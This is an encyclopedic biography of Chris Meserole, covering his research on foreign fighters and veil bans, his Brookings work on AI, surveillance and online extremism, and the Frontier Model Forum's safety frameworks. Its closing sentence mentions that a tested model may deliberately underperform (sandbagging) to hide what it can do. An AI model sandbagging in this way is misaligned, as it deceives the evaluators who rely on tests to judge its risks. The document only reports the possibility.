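# Chris Meserole: career, research and work at the Frontier Model Forum

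## Education and early research on terrorism, 2002 to 2017

Chris Meserole is a political scientist who worked for eight years at the Brookings Institution, a public policy research institute in Washington, and became the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum in October 2023. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of frontier AI. It defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so the threshold rises over time. Meserole first studied religion and political violence, and used machine learning in that research before he wrote about it as a policy problem.

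### Degrees, posts and dissertation

Meserole's 2017 CV, the fullest that Brookings has posted, lists an A.B. from Harvard with highest honors in his field (2002) and a Hoopes Prize, which Harvard gives for outstanding undergraduate theses. It also lists a Master of Divinity (M.Div., 2009), the usual degree for future clergy, and a Master of Sacred Theology (S.T.M., 2010) from Yale Divinity School, along with a certificate in modern Middle Eastern studies. His 2021 CV gives the same years for the Yale degrees, but a shorter CV from January 2020 puts both under 2010, probably to save a line.

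Meserole received a Ph.D. in government and politics from the University of Maryland in 2017. His fields were comparative politics and political methodology. He was a pre-doctoral fellow at Brookings in 2015–16 and a post-doctoral fellow there in 2016–17. In 2017 he became a fellow in Brookings's Foreign Policy program, attached to its Center for Middle East Policy.

His dissertation, *Essays on Modern Religious Conflict*, consists of three studies. In one, he uses a dataset he built on the religious claims and recruitment practices of rebel groups in civil wars from 1989 to 2009, and finds that religious militants target civilians more extensively than non-religious ones. In another, he examines why some religious organizations protest peacefully while others turn to violence. He argues that an organization's political theology constrains what it will do, and that groups with exclusionary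 theologies are the most likely to fight. The third study, on why some countries sent more fighters to Syria than others, grew out of a project that had already drawn criticism in print.

### "The French Connection"

A few weeks before the November 2015 attacks in Paris, Meserole and William McCants, a Brookings scholar of jihadism, began collecting data on where the foreign recruits of the Islamic State (ISIS) came from. Most research at the time looked at recruits' psychology and social networks. Meserole and McCants instead studied the position of Sunni Muslims in each country, according to *What Can the U.S. Learn from Radicalization in the French-Speaking World?*, a 2016 New Yorker article reposted by the Washington Institute.

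McCants and Meserole published their first results in March 2016, days after the bombings in Brussels, in a Foreign Affairs article titled *The French connection*. They took counts of Sunni foreign fighters from the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation and Political Violence, and counts of Sunni terrorist attacks from the University of Maryland's START project, and looked for what best predicted each country's rate. For foreign fighters, they divided the number of fighters by the number of Muslim residents. Britain had sent far more fighters than Belgium, and Saudi Arabia had sent several thousand, but Belgium's rate was well above both.

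McCants and Meserole tested several dozen variables, according to a Haaretz column by the journalist Gershom Gorenberg, excerpted in South Jerusalem's *My new column is up at Haaretz*. They did not name their model in their Foreign Affairs article. Meserole used Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART) in his dissertation study of the same fighters, and the results in the article resemble those the method produces.

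A regression tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether French is a national language and then whether youth unemployment exceeds 10 percent, and predicts a rate for each resulting group of countries. BART adds up many small trees, each fitted to what the others leave unexplained, with a Bayesian prior that stops any one tree from dominating. Researchers don't have to assume beforehand that a relationship is a straight line, and variables the trees split on repeatedly count as important.

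Whether a country was Francophone, meaning that it listed French as a national language or once had, predicted its fighter rate better than wealth, education, health or internet access did. According to Gorenberg, the five countries with the highest rates were Jordan, Lebanon, Tunisia, Belgium and France, and the rates in other countries were much lower. All five except Jordan count as Francophone.

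Youth unemployment and urbanization also predicted militancy, though less strongly and only within certain ranges. Higher youth unemployment was associated with more militancy where the rate was between 10 and 30 percent, but made no difference outside that range. For urbanization, the range was 60 to 80 percent. Both variables had their strongest effects in Francophone countries. Of more than 1,000 pairs of variables, the pairings of Francophone status with youth unemployment and with urbanization both ranked among the 15 most predictive. The Francophone effect was also strongest where literacy, infrastructure and health care were best, which led the authors to doubt that colonial plunder caused it.

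McCants and Meserole interpreted the language as a proxy for French political culture, especially a "more aggressive" secularism than the British kind. They suggested that unemployed young men get into trouble, that big cities put some of them in touch with radicals, and that the radicals' case is more appealing in a country with strident secularism. They called this guesswork and said the initial findings "may be way off."

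### Prediction and cause

A factor can predict an outcome very well without causing it. Suppose five of ten towns have a lighthouse, and each of those five has eight drownings a year while the others have none. Knowing which towns have lighthouses would be an excellent way to predict where the next drowning will happen. But those towns have both lighthouses and drownings because they are by the sea, so demolishing the lighthouses would prevent no drownings and might cause a few more.

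McCants and Meserole made two claims that need separate tests. They predicted that Francophone countries have unusually high rates of Sunni foreign fighters, and they explained this partly by French-style secularism. The prediction can be true even if the explanation is false, but if the prediction is false, there is little left to explain. Their critics tended to attack both claims at once.

### Objections to the prediction

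The most direct criticism came five years later from Adam-Troian (2021), a psychologist at Keele University, who argued in *The French (non)Connection* that France does not have an unusual rate of radicalization. Using figures from the economists Benmelech and Klor, he ranked countries by ISIS fighters per million Muslims. Finland, Ireland, Belgium, Sweden and Austria had the highest rates, from about 619 to 1,591. France ranked 11th at 342, and the United Kingdom 16th at 256.

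Adam-Troian presented this as a correction, wrongly claiming that McCants and Meserole had divided by total population. They had already divided by Muslim residents, as he recommended, so the disagreement must come from something else, such as different fighter counts or different estimates of Muslim populations. Small numbers also affect the top of his ranking. At 1,591 per million, a Muslim community of 50,000 would supply about 80 fighters, so a few dozen more or fewer would move a country several places.

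Even so, if using another reasonable set of figures moves France from the top five to the European average, the finding about France, which gave the article its title, is fragile. But Belgium stays near the top in both rankings, and France stays about a third above Britain.

Soon after the original article, Galbert, Haddad and Rehman made a related point in *Misconnecting the Dots*, their reply in The American Interest, noting that Sweden and Denmark had more jihadists per capita than France. Two exceptions don't refute a statistical predictor, which only has to do better than its rivals on average, but they do count against any idea that France and Belgium were unique.

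Their objection about Lebanon is weaker. They wrote that most Lebanese fighters in Syria and Iraq were probably Hizballah militiamen, and that Hizballah has little to do with French secularism. But Hizballah is Shia, and McCants and Meserole were counting Sunni fighters.

In *The French Disconnection*, Decottignies (2016) complained that a study of Sunni militancy around the world had ended up focusing on two European countries with just over one percent of the world's population. Decottignies, a French diplomat in residence at the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, saw this as a lesson in the pitfalls of data-based analysis. His complaint contains a sound statistical worry. A yes-or-no variable picked from several dozen candidates, with much of its power coming from four countries, could have come out on top partly by luck. One of the four, Lebanon, borders Syria,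 as Jordan does, so its high rate can be explained without the French language. One of the other three ranks lower in Adam-Troian's figures.

*There is more to Sunni militancy than language and culture*, by a Brookings colleague of the two authors, cited the French scholar Gilles Kepel's observation that the largest number of Belgian fighters came from the Flemish-speaking part of the country. This doesn't strictly contradict the prediction, which concerned whole countries, but classifying Belgium as Francophone does little to explain the young men from Flanders.

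### Objections to the explanation

Most of the other replies do not address the prediction. The Brookings colleague said the paper confused correlation with causation and pointed to Belgium's five governments, which coordinated poorly on the rise of jihadism. That may help explain why the attacks in Brussels succeeded, but it has less bearing on why Belgians left for Syria. The colleague also conceded part of the case by describing growing dissatisfaction among French Muslims with the 2004 law against conspicuous religious signs in public schools.

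Decottignies questioned whether the Francophone countries shared a political culture, asking readers to imagine an "English political culture" covering the United States, Palau and Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe. Galbert and colleagues described differences among the countries. French speakers made up 38 percent of the population in Lebanon, 54 percent in Tunisia and 72 percent in Belgium. Belgium is federal, while France is centralized. Tunisian secularism owed more to pan-Arab nationalism than to France, and Tunisia remained the largest source of fighters after an Islamist party took office. Lebanon organizes its state around religious communities. This is a strong objection to "French political culture" as a cause, because the culture would have to exist in each of these countries to have an effect there.

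They also drew on the journalist David Thomson's interviews with French fighters. Most of the men had grown up in working-class neighborhoods, but only a minority felt disenfranchised, and many had little or no religious background before they left. Thomson did find that veil bans mattered to those who had already adopted a stricter form of Islam. Although interviews like these can show that secularism was not the motive for many recruits, they can't rule out an effect on a country's total, since a policy that led a few hundred more people to leave would be enough to change the rates.

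Meserole told the New Yorker that the criticism he took most seriously was that recruitment happened inside social networks, which national statistics don't capture. Many of the terrorists were of Moroccan descent, and many came from a handful of neighborhoods, which raised doubts about comparing countries such as Belgium and Denmark. He responded by comparing countries with large Moroccan populations. France had about 1.5 million Moroccans and had sent an estimated 1,200 jihadists, or 80 per 100,000 Moroccans, while Spain had 800,000 and had sent 75, or roughly 9 per 100,000. Italy's Moroccan population was about the same size as Belgium's, roughly 500,000, yet fewer than a fifth as many fighters had left from Italy.

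The comparison shows that Moroccan origin alone cannot account for the pattern, but it is rough because the fighter totals cover everyone who left a country, including converts and people of Algerian or Tunisian descent, who are numerous in France. It also does not separate French secularism from other things that set Moroccan life in France and Belgium apart, such as the recruiting networks established there.

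### From French culture to veil bans

A second article narrowed the explanation within weeks. It appeared on April 25, 2016, and Enterprise's *The French Connection, Explaining Sunni militancy around the world* (2016) summarized it as a closer look at radicalization, enforced secularism and national debates over Islamic veils. This was an improvement because veil bans, unlike political cultures, have dates. France passed a law against face veils in public in 2010, Belgium did so in 2011, and Tunisia began enforcing an older ban in 2006.

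Evidence from Quebec gave the idea some support. The terrorism researcher Amarnath Amarasingam had studied 16 people who left the province for Syria, 14 of them after a failed campaign to ban the niqab at citizenship ceremonies. Relatives told him the bill had been a "big catalyst." Meserole said that was when "I thought we might actually be on to something." The family interviews are better evidence than the timing of the departures, because the war was drawing more foreigners in those years and departures would have been concentrated later anyway.

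Meserole's spreadsheet had a variable for forced secularization, the cause proposed in the theory, but it did not predict much. He pointed out that the variable grouped the Francophone countries with repressive states such as China and Turkmenistan. His working theory became "laïcité et liberté", the idea that France and Belgium pressed secularism on Muslims but also left them free to organize against it. That could well be right, but he fitted the theory to a few countries after seeing which ones had high rates, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

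For the dissertation he built a dataset that scored how far each country had debated, introduced or implemented national restrictions on Islamic headdress between 2006 and 2011, before most of the fighters left. This score was an important predictor of fighter outflows in the BART model. It also fits the Belgian case better than the language variable did. Galbert and colleagues had observed that Flemish authorities were often stricter about headscarves in schools than French-speaking ones. If most Belgian fighters came from Flanders, that is evidence against the French-language explanation and, if anything, weak evidence for the veil hypothesis.

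Later research on the question is mixed. Manchanda and Saiya (2019), in *Why veil restrictions increase the risk of terrorism in Europe*, reported a strong positive correlation between restrictions and terrorist activity, and suggested resentment and the isolation of Muslim women as possible reasons. They measured terrorism in Europe, whereas Meserole measured departures for Syria. Adam-Troian accepted the correlation with attacks but cited a 2017 study by Veikkola that found no link between veil bans and counts of foreign fighters. He inferred that Islamist groups choose to attack countries whose policies they hate but do not win more recruits there. Veikkola's result may differ from Meserole's partly because Meserole also scored countries that had debated a ban but never passed one.

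Adam-Troian also proposed that French secularism may protect against radicalization, since France has severe job discrimination against Muslims but only an average rate of fighters. He offered this as a hypothesis for further research, but it shares a weakness he found in his opponents' work, because it infers a cause from a comparison of countries that differ in many other ways.

In his 2017 CV, Meserole listed a Brookings report, "Veiled Rhetoric: Syrian Foreign Fighters and the Global Veil Ban Wave," as forthcoming. He listed neither that report nor "The French Connection" in his 2020 and 2021 CVs, by which time he had moved to technology policy.

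## Technology policy and AI governance at Brookings, 2018 to 2023

Meserole moved into technology policy gradually. While still working on foreign fighters, he wrote "National Security in a Data Age" for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Brookings then published his "Terrorism in the Smartphone Era" in September 2017. All the later writing listed in the CV that Brookings posted in 2020 is about AI, disinformation, surveillance or online extremism.

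### Posts in the Initiative

Brookings set up its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative in 2018 to work on the responsible governance of AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, the initiative supported projects across the institution, including research on bias and discrimination, global inequality and democratic legitimacy.

Meserole became the Initiative's deputy director in 2019 and its director of research and policy in 2020, probably in the second half of the year, since Catholic World Report's *China turns surveillance state on religious gatherings* (2020) still listed him as deputy director that July. His CV of January 2021 lists the research and policy post as his current one, so he became director of the whole Initiative between then and October 2023, when he left for the Forum. His Brookings Institution profile page, *Chris Meserole*,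 gives the title of director without a date. He may already have been promoted by September 2022, when the Brookings Institution's *Technology and the Security of Democratic Societies* (2022) listed Jessica Brandt as the Initiative's policy director, a role that had been part of his old job.

From 2019 he also taught at Georgetown University as an adjunct professor, and in 2019–20 he helped lead a Brookings working group on disinformation.

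### Essays on AI in 2018

In October 2018, the Brookings Institution published Meserole's explainer *What is machine learning*, which starts from the idea that much of what people call intelligence is skill at estimating probabilities. Its example is a deep neural network that detects faces in pictures. Units in the first layer learn to detect lines and curves. The next layer combines these into corners and circles, and later layers detect eyes and then two eyes and a nose. Finally, the network estimates the probability that the picture contains a face. The researcher supplies the pictures and chooses the number of layers and units. Training determines what each unit detects, starting with a guess and adjusting it after each pass through the data.

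A model that learns this way will reproduce the biases in its data and do badly on cases the data lack. It is also easy to fool: a few stickers can stop it from recognizing a stop sign. Meserole thought language would be a harder limit, because a network can learn that "king" and "queen" are statistically related without any notion of royalty or gender. He therefore expected a ceiling on how intelligent such systems could become. That forecast has held up poorly, because later conversational systems are also deep neural networks and can do far more than he treated as achievable.

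His other argument about limits is better. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, needs a person to define success, so it cannot settle whether American foreign policy should put security ahead of economic development, even with more computing power. But he also predicted that AI would not be automating such tradeoffs in the White House any time soon. That doesn't follow, because officials can hand a decision to a machine whether or not they should.

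In *Wars of None* (2018), Meserole asked whether AI would favor rebels or governments. The Lawfare essay reviewed Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, about autonomous weapons, and *Small Wars, Big Data*, by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro. Meserole took from the second book the idea that insurgencies are contests over information. Rebels hide among civilians, so the government needs civilians to identify them. Berman, Felter and Shapiro found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell as cell phone networks spread, apparently because people could inform anonymously.

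Meserole described two possible futures. If capable AI is cheap and widely available, insurgents could build makeshift autonomous weapons. He imagined an attack like the one on Mumbai, but carried out with swarms of armed drones. If AI works best at large scale, a government with enough cameras and computing power could track everyone and stop relying on informants. He called this a "big brother" approach to counterinsurgency and cited Xinjiang, in western China, as an early version. He guessed that both would happen, with rebels gaining in weak states and finding it harder to operate almost everywhere else.

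His third essay that year was about great powers and what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which two countries that both want peace can end up at war. Neither is sure what the other intends or how strong it is. If one buys weapons as a precaution, the other can't tell whether it is preparing to attack, so it buys more weapons of its own. The first country then has more reason to worry than it did at the start.

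In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018), Meserole argued that new technology makes the dilemma worse by adding uncertainty about how it will be used and how powerful it is. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but nobody knew how armies would use them until Germany's blitzkrieg. Early in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other's missiles might be more powerful. AI creates both kinds of uncertainty, because armies are building it into tanks, submarines, command centers and supply systems, with effects on combat that are hard to foresee, and its progress is predictable only in the short run.

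For the first problem he recommended war games and public demonstrations, such as a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones. He considered three policies for the second, harder problem. Full cooperation would make each country depend on a rival it distrusted. Full competition would be ruinously expensive and would make each side's abilities harder to see, because commercial markets reveal much about what a country's AI can do. He preferred a mixture, the "least worst option", in which the two countries would trade fairly freely in AI applications, restrict the hardware needed to make them, and set up channels for sharing information about the restricted technologies.

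The mixture shares one of the faults he found in full competition. He says the greatest uncertainty is how powerful AI will become, which depends partly on hardware, yet he would cut trade in hardware. The plan therefore depends heavily on the information channels, which work only if both governments share information they would rather keep secret.

### Exporting digital authoritarianism

Meserole and Alina Polyakova, a Brookings colleague who studied Russia, wrote "Disinformation Wars" for *Foreign Policy* in May 2018. In late summer 2019 they published a longer policy brief, *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, on how authoritarian governments use digital technology to surveil, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad. They argued that China and Russia had each developed a way of doing this and were selling it.

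China's version is expensive and thorough. The government took control of the internet in 1996, when only 150,000 Chinese were online, and more than sixty agencies now oversee it. In 2005, the government also began linking street cameras into a national network. A later program, Sharp Eyes, was meant to connect the cameras with smartphones and televisions, and Chinese companies developed AI to pick out individuals in the footage. Polyakova and Meserole called the planned national "social credit" score more an aspiration than a reality.

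The most extreme use was in Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding up to a million people in camps and prisons. Police checkpoints had iris scanners and access to camera feeds. Officers collected DNA from Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people, and could make them install spyware on their phones. Every vehicle had to carry a satellite navigation system.

At least 18 countries were using Chinese surveillance systems, and at least 36 governments had held Chinese-led training on "new media" or "information management". Ethiopia's security services used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor opposition activists and journalists. Venezuela hired ZTE to build a national identity card and a database that would combine people's transactions with their birthdays and social media accounts. In Ecuador, 4,300 cameras sent footage to the intelligence services. Zimbabwe and Angola had signed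 AI partnerships with Chinese companies, and Malaysia had equipped its armed services with Chinese facial recognition. Singapore and Dubai had projects of their own.

Russia relies less on filtering and more on intimidation. Its interception system, SORM, sends the security service a copy of everything that passes through a network. Internet providers must install the equipment, and broad laws on "extremist" or "undesirable" material give officials grounds to act on what they find. The system has obvious gaps. In 2018, the regulator tried to block the messaging app Telegram and failed, even though it blocked at least 18 million internet addresses and disrupted banks and transport.

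Even so, Polyakova and Meserole thought the Russian model might spread further in the long run, because most governments have budgets and technical skills closer to Russia's than to China's. Kazakhstan, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan had systems modeled on SORM, and one Russian supplier had customers in the Middle East and Latin America. They had less evidence for Russia than for China. Most countries that had adopted the Russian model were former Soviet republics, so their shared past may explain its success there as much as its price does. Russia's more distinctive export was disinformation, which it used to divide other societies, whereas China mostly tried to improve its own image.

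They recommended tighter export controls on the advanced processors and sensors that China still bought from the West, and heavy sanctions on companies, including American, European and Israeli ones, that supply governments practicing mass surveillance without safeguards. They also wanted democracies to write a code of conduct with technology companies and civil society, teach young people to recognize manipulation, and offer surveillance technology that improves security while protecting civil liberties. They did not specify what that technology would look like.

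### Supply or demand

In February 2020, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss published a different account, *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*. She was answering a broader view, recently voiced by the US defense secretary, that China was exporting its surveillance state, and she did not name Polyakova and Meserole. She agreed that China subsidized and sold surveillance equipment, but argued that demand for it, and how governments used it, depended more on local politics than on Chinese strategy.

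Saudi Arabia, for instance, bought from Huawei but also from Google, Amazon, Britain's BAE and Japan's NEC. Weiss cited research by Maria Repnikova finding that Chinese training sessions were more about showing off China's success than teaching foreign officials to copy it, so the figure of 36 governments may mean little. Weiss also read Ecuador's case differently, as one of voters and institutions rejecting surveillance. A new administration took office there in 2017, began investigating abuses of the camera system and opened its records to the New York Times.

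She also argued that governments that buy surveillance technology differ from those that decline it, and that a repressive government without cameras might have relied on informers instead. Critics of "The French Connection" had made much the same objection. The number of countries using Chinese systems doesn't measure how much repression the equipment has added.

Weiss seems right about what the examples can prove. But she conceded that Chinese financing had helped the technology spread, and a government that already wants to watch its opponents will watch them more if it is offered cheap equipment and a loan. The disagreement matters most for policy, because if demand is local, sanctions on one supplier will mostly send buyers to another. That is a good reason to include Western companies, as Polyakova and Meserole did.

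### Testimony on religion in China

In July 2020, Meserole presented the argument to the U.S. Commission on International Religious Freedom, a bipartisan federal advisory body. In his written testimony, *Technological surveillance of religion in China*, he explained that the Communist Party had long been able to repress public worship but had found private religion much harder to monitor. Cameras and phones had made it easier. Location data could reveal when members of an underground network met, and officials had detained people for texting verses of the Quran. Police were also using commercial software from Chinese companies to guess from video whether someone belonged to a religious minority, though Meserole thought the software was probably inaccurate.

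He traced the method to Tibet, where in 2011 the party secretary, Chen Quanguo, divided towns into cells, each with a police unit that had access to video and communications within it. Chen took the system to Xinjiang in 2016. A platform commissioned the next year combined data from checkpoints, phones and vehicles. Because the rules on "extremism" were vague, officials could usually find something in the data to justify detention.

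Meserole asked the United States to press Muslim allies to speak out, demand independent inspections of camps and prisons, develop standards for responsible AI, and consider taking part in the 2022 Beijing Olympics only if mass repression ended. He also proposed that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan to block sales to China of photolithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. This was more practical than the restrictions he had wanted in 2018 on neuromorphic chips and quantum computers, which were still largely experimental. He called it a targeted control, but it would affect Chinese companies that make chips for phones and cars as well as those that make chips for surveillance.

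### Terrorist lists and online extremism

Meserole returned to his earlier subject in his work with Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Brookings. Social media companies often used outside lists to decide which accounts belonged to terrorists. *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists* (2019), which Meserole and Byman wrote for a research network run by the Royal United Services Institute in London, explained why this was risky. It defined a terrorist entity as a non-governmental actor that uses or threatens violence against noncombatants to intimidate a wider population or a government, for a political, religious, ethnic or ideological aim. The definition excludes peaceful dissidents, armies, ordinary criminals and rebels who attack only soldiers.

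A global company needs a list that applies such a definition evenly, covers every country and stays up to date. Meserole and Byman found that no existing type of list did all of this:

| Requirement | Academic lists | Civil society lists | Government lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the definition evenly | Yes | No | No |
| Covers every country | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stays up to date | No | Yes | No |

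One academic dataset released in 2019 contained no data after 2016. Civil society groups tracked attacks quickly, but mostly in their own countries and in line with their own missions. Governments had money and classified intelligence, but some, such as Syria's, called peaceful protesters terrorists.

Meserole and Byman proposed a shared database of possible terrorist entities, from which companies could produce different lists by applying different criteria. This would spread the cost, up to several million dollars a year, among companies and force each one to state its rules. The database would help less with people like the Christchurch gunman, whom they cited as a reason for real-time updates, because police had not known of him beforehand and a list could have added him only after the killings.

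That August, after a white nationalist's mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, they wrote a more combative article for Foreign Affairs, which Majalla reprinted as *How Big Tech Can Fight White Supremacist Terrorism*. They urged companies to treat white supremacist content as they treated jihadi content, hire more and better-trained moderators, publish the names of banned groups, and limit live-streaming. They also wanted large companies to share more information with small ones, an idea similar to the information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members later signed.

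The article goes further than the paper. Meserole and Byman had defined terrorism by violence so that companies would not have to judge beliefs, but now they wanted all "hateful ideologies" treated alike, which requires such judgments. As a partial safeguard, companies would report how much legitimate material they removed by mistake, so that outsiders could see when moderation had gone too far.

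### Recommendation algorithms and the Christchurch Call

New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in May 2019, two months after the attack, as a pledge by governments and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. In the Foreign Affairs article, Meserole and Byman called it an admirable start that was short on specifics. Meserole joined the Call's advisory network the same year, and in 2022 he opened the session on algorithmic transparency at its leaders' summit.

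Companies that joined the Christchurch Call had promised to review algorithms that might amplify terrorist content. In 2020, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Google, Facebook and other large companies had created in 2017, set up a working group on the subject. Meserole led it jointly with Google and the New Zealand government.

The group's first report, *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group Part 1* (GIFCT, 2021), covers search, recommendation and advertising systems and the ways extremists might exploit each. Extremists could, for example, fill a "data void" by posting propaganda under a new search term just after a news event, before anything else appears under it. A companion report covers positive interventions to counter extremism.

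The group also reviewed 11 studies and counted eight as suggesting that algorithms can amplify extremist content, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. One of the eight found that the posts Reddit users had voted up were more extreme than a random sample, a result that largely reflects how users voted. Another found amplification on YouTube but none on Reddit or Gab. A third found that YouTube viewers could reach "Alt-Right" material from neighboring communities, but not through recommendations. Only two of the 11 studies used experimental conditions that accounted for personalization, and most appeared before or during 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to show less borderline material.

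The group acknowledged most of these limits and called for research on more platforms, languages and regions, as well as common measures and safe ways for companies to share data. In 2022, Tom Thorley of GIFCT worked with Meserole and Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology to assess three methods for doing this research (Saltman, 2022, *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs*). They recommended holding meetings on whether two of the methods were legally and technically feasible, and redesigning the third to protect privacy.

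### The dialogue with China

In October 2019 Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts on matters their governments find hard to discuss. This one was a modest version of the channels Meserole had recommended the year before. China Daily, a Chinese state-run newspaper, calls him a founding member of the dialogue, and his Frontier Model Forum biography says he organized such a dialogue with a focus on AI safety and testing. According to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, and the two sides met in neutral countries.

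Its main publication is a glossary of AI terms, released in August 2024, after Meserole had left Brookings. Each side wrote its own definitions so that the other could see what it meant. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that comparing the definitions helped show where the two sides saw risks differently. This addresses part of the security dilemma, since a country that misunderstands a rival's words may misjudge its intentions, but neither side can learn from a glossary how powerful the other's weapons are.

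Xiao and Zhu, writing from the Chinese side in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, said the talks progressed haltingly between 2019 and 2024. The talks continued, and Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds. In May 2026 the two countries' heads of state agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI. Track 2 talks are partly meant to prepare for such agreements, but by then both governments had many other reasons to discuss AI.

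## Building the Frontier Model Forum, October 2023 to early 2026

On October 25, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Meserole, who had been directing the Initiative at Brookings, would be the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists his four tasks: advancing AI safety research, identifying best practices for frontier models, sharing knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and supporting the use of AI on society's biggest challenges. Meserole said that the most powerful models held enormous promise, but that "we need to better understand how to safely develop and evaluate them."

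The first three tasks are close to the Frontier Model Forum's current mandates: best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. The Forum no longer treats the fourth as a line of work, and now mentions society's needs only as a reason for making AI safe.

The companies also promised a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, an advisory board with a range of perspectives to guide the Forum's strategy, and a process for developers to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The fund has made two rounds of grants. When it was announced, one donor, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, had not yet formally committed its money, according to a footnote in *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), OpenAI's copy of the announcement. The disclosure process became the information-sharing agreement of March 2025, 17 months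 later.

The Frontier Model Forum had promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months," and of its promises this one would have done the most to bring outsiders into its decisions. Two years later, the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* listed a governing board but no advisory board, and the Forum's description of its governance doesn't mention one either.

### Structure, members and money

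The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Unlike a charity, it may lobby without limit for its members. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, a policy its members could change. It does answer government requests for comment, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five responses between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the US government's AI Action Plan.

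A company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, it must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside research. Its internal safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. The company must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

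Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, making six members. Meserole said he was "thrilled to welcome" them, and the Frontier Model Forum said both had a record of building safety measures into their development process. The membership criteria include having a review process that could stop a release, which is easier to check than whether the process would stop one when a lot of money was at stake.

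Each member company has one seat on the board. The annual report lists six board members. Four work in policy or public affairs, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and the other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. In those two years, it spent 55 to 61 percent of its money on programs and 35 to 42 percent on administration. Its revenue comes from membership fees, which averaged $500,000 per company in 2025, a very small expense for firms of this size.

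Meserole therefore reports to employees of the companies whose safety practices he is supposed to improve, and those companies also fund his organization. The Forum describes this arrangement openly, saying that representatives of its members oversee it and that it provides public benefits. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum argued that it was uniquely suited to finding shared solutions because it was the only industry-supported body devoted to frontier AI safety.

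This argument has some merit. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they are more likely to discuss them in a body they control. The members also compete with one another, so no single company can easily run the Forum for its own benefit. But the director has no outside board members to support him and no other source of income, so he would find it hard to publish a finding that all six companies disliked or that made one of them look reckless.

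This suggests reading the Forum's reports as accounts of what its members can agree to say in public, though it doesn't show that anyone has stopped Meserole from publishing anything. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, apparently sees his role similarly, since it gave him an AI Impact award in the industry category.

### What a frontier AI framework contains

Much of the Forum's published work concerns frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' written plans for assessing a model's most dangerous capabilities and responding when those capabilities pass set thresholds. Meserole wrote in his December 2025 *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* that the Forum had "played a key role in pioneering" these frameworks.

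Frontier AI safety frameworks began in late 2023 with documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organization METR, according to a June 2025 Frontier Model Forum report on risks and thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to write their own. The Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that November, when only a handful of firms had published a framework. By June 2025, all six Forum members had done so. The Forum probably helped them compare approaches, but the Seoul promise would have given them a reason to write frameworks anyway. Its clearer contribution is a series of reports explaining how the frameworks work.

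A developer first decides which risks belong in its framework. The Forum reserves frameworks for risks that a model would make worse than existing tools do, that could severely harm many people or cause tens of billions of dollars in damage, and that have a credible path to happening. The harm might also be irreversible or arrive too quickly to correct. Three areas usually qualify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behavior, such as a model that automates AI research. Every member's framework names cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

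The developer then sets thresholds. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without more safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology," in a scenario where it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer may still release a model that crosses this threshold, but first it has to add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using a separate threshold for acceptable development or deployment.

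To find out whether a model has crossed the first line, developers use three kinds of test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains with the example of biological weapons:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently does worse on biology benchmarks, it probably poses no greater risk.
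- A bottleneck assessment looks for the skills that experts think keep most people from building a weapon. If laboratory technique is one of them, testers check whether the model can help a novice carry out laboratory procedures.
- A threat simulation assessment has novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without it. Testers then measure how much the model raises their success rate.

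Simulations give the most direct evidence but take the most work, so developers can begin with comparisons and go further only if the results leave doubt. A low score is not always reassuring, because the model may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (which researchers call sandbagging).

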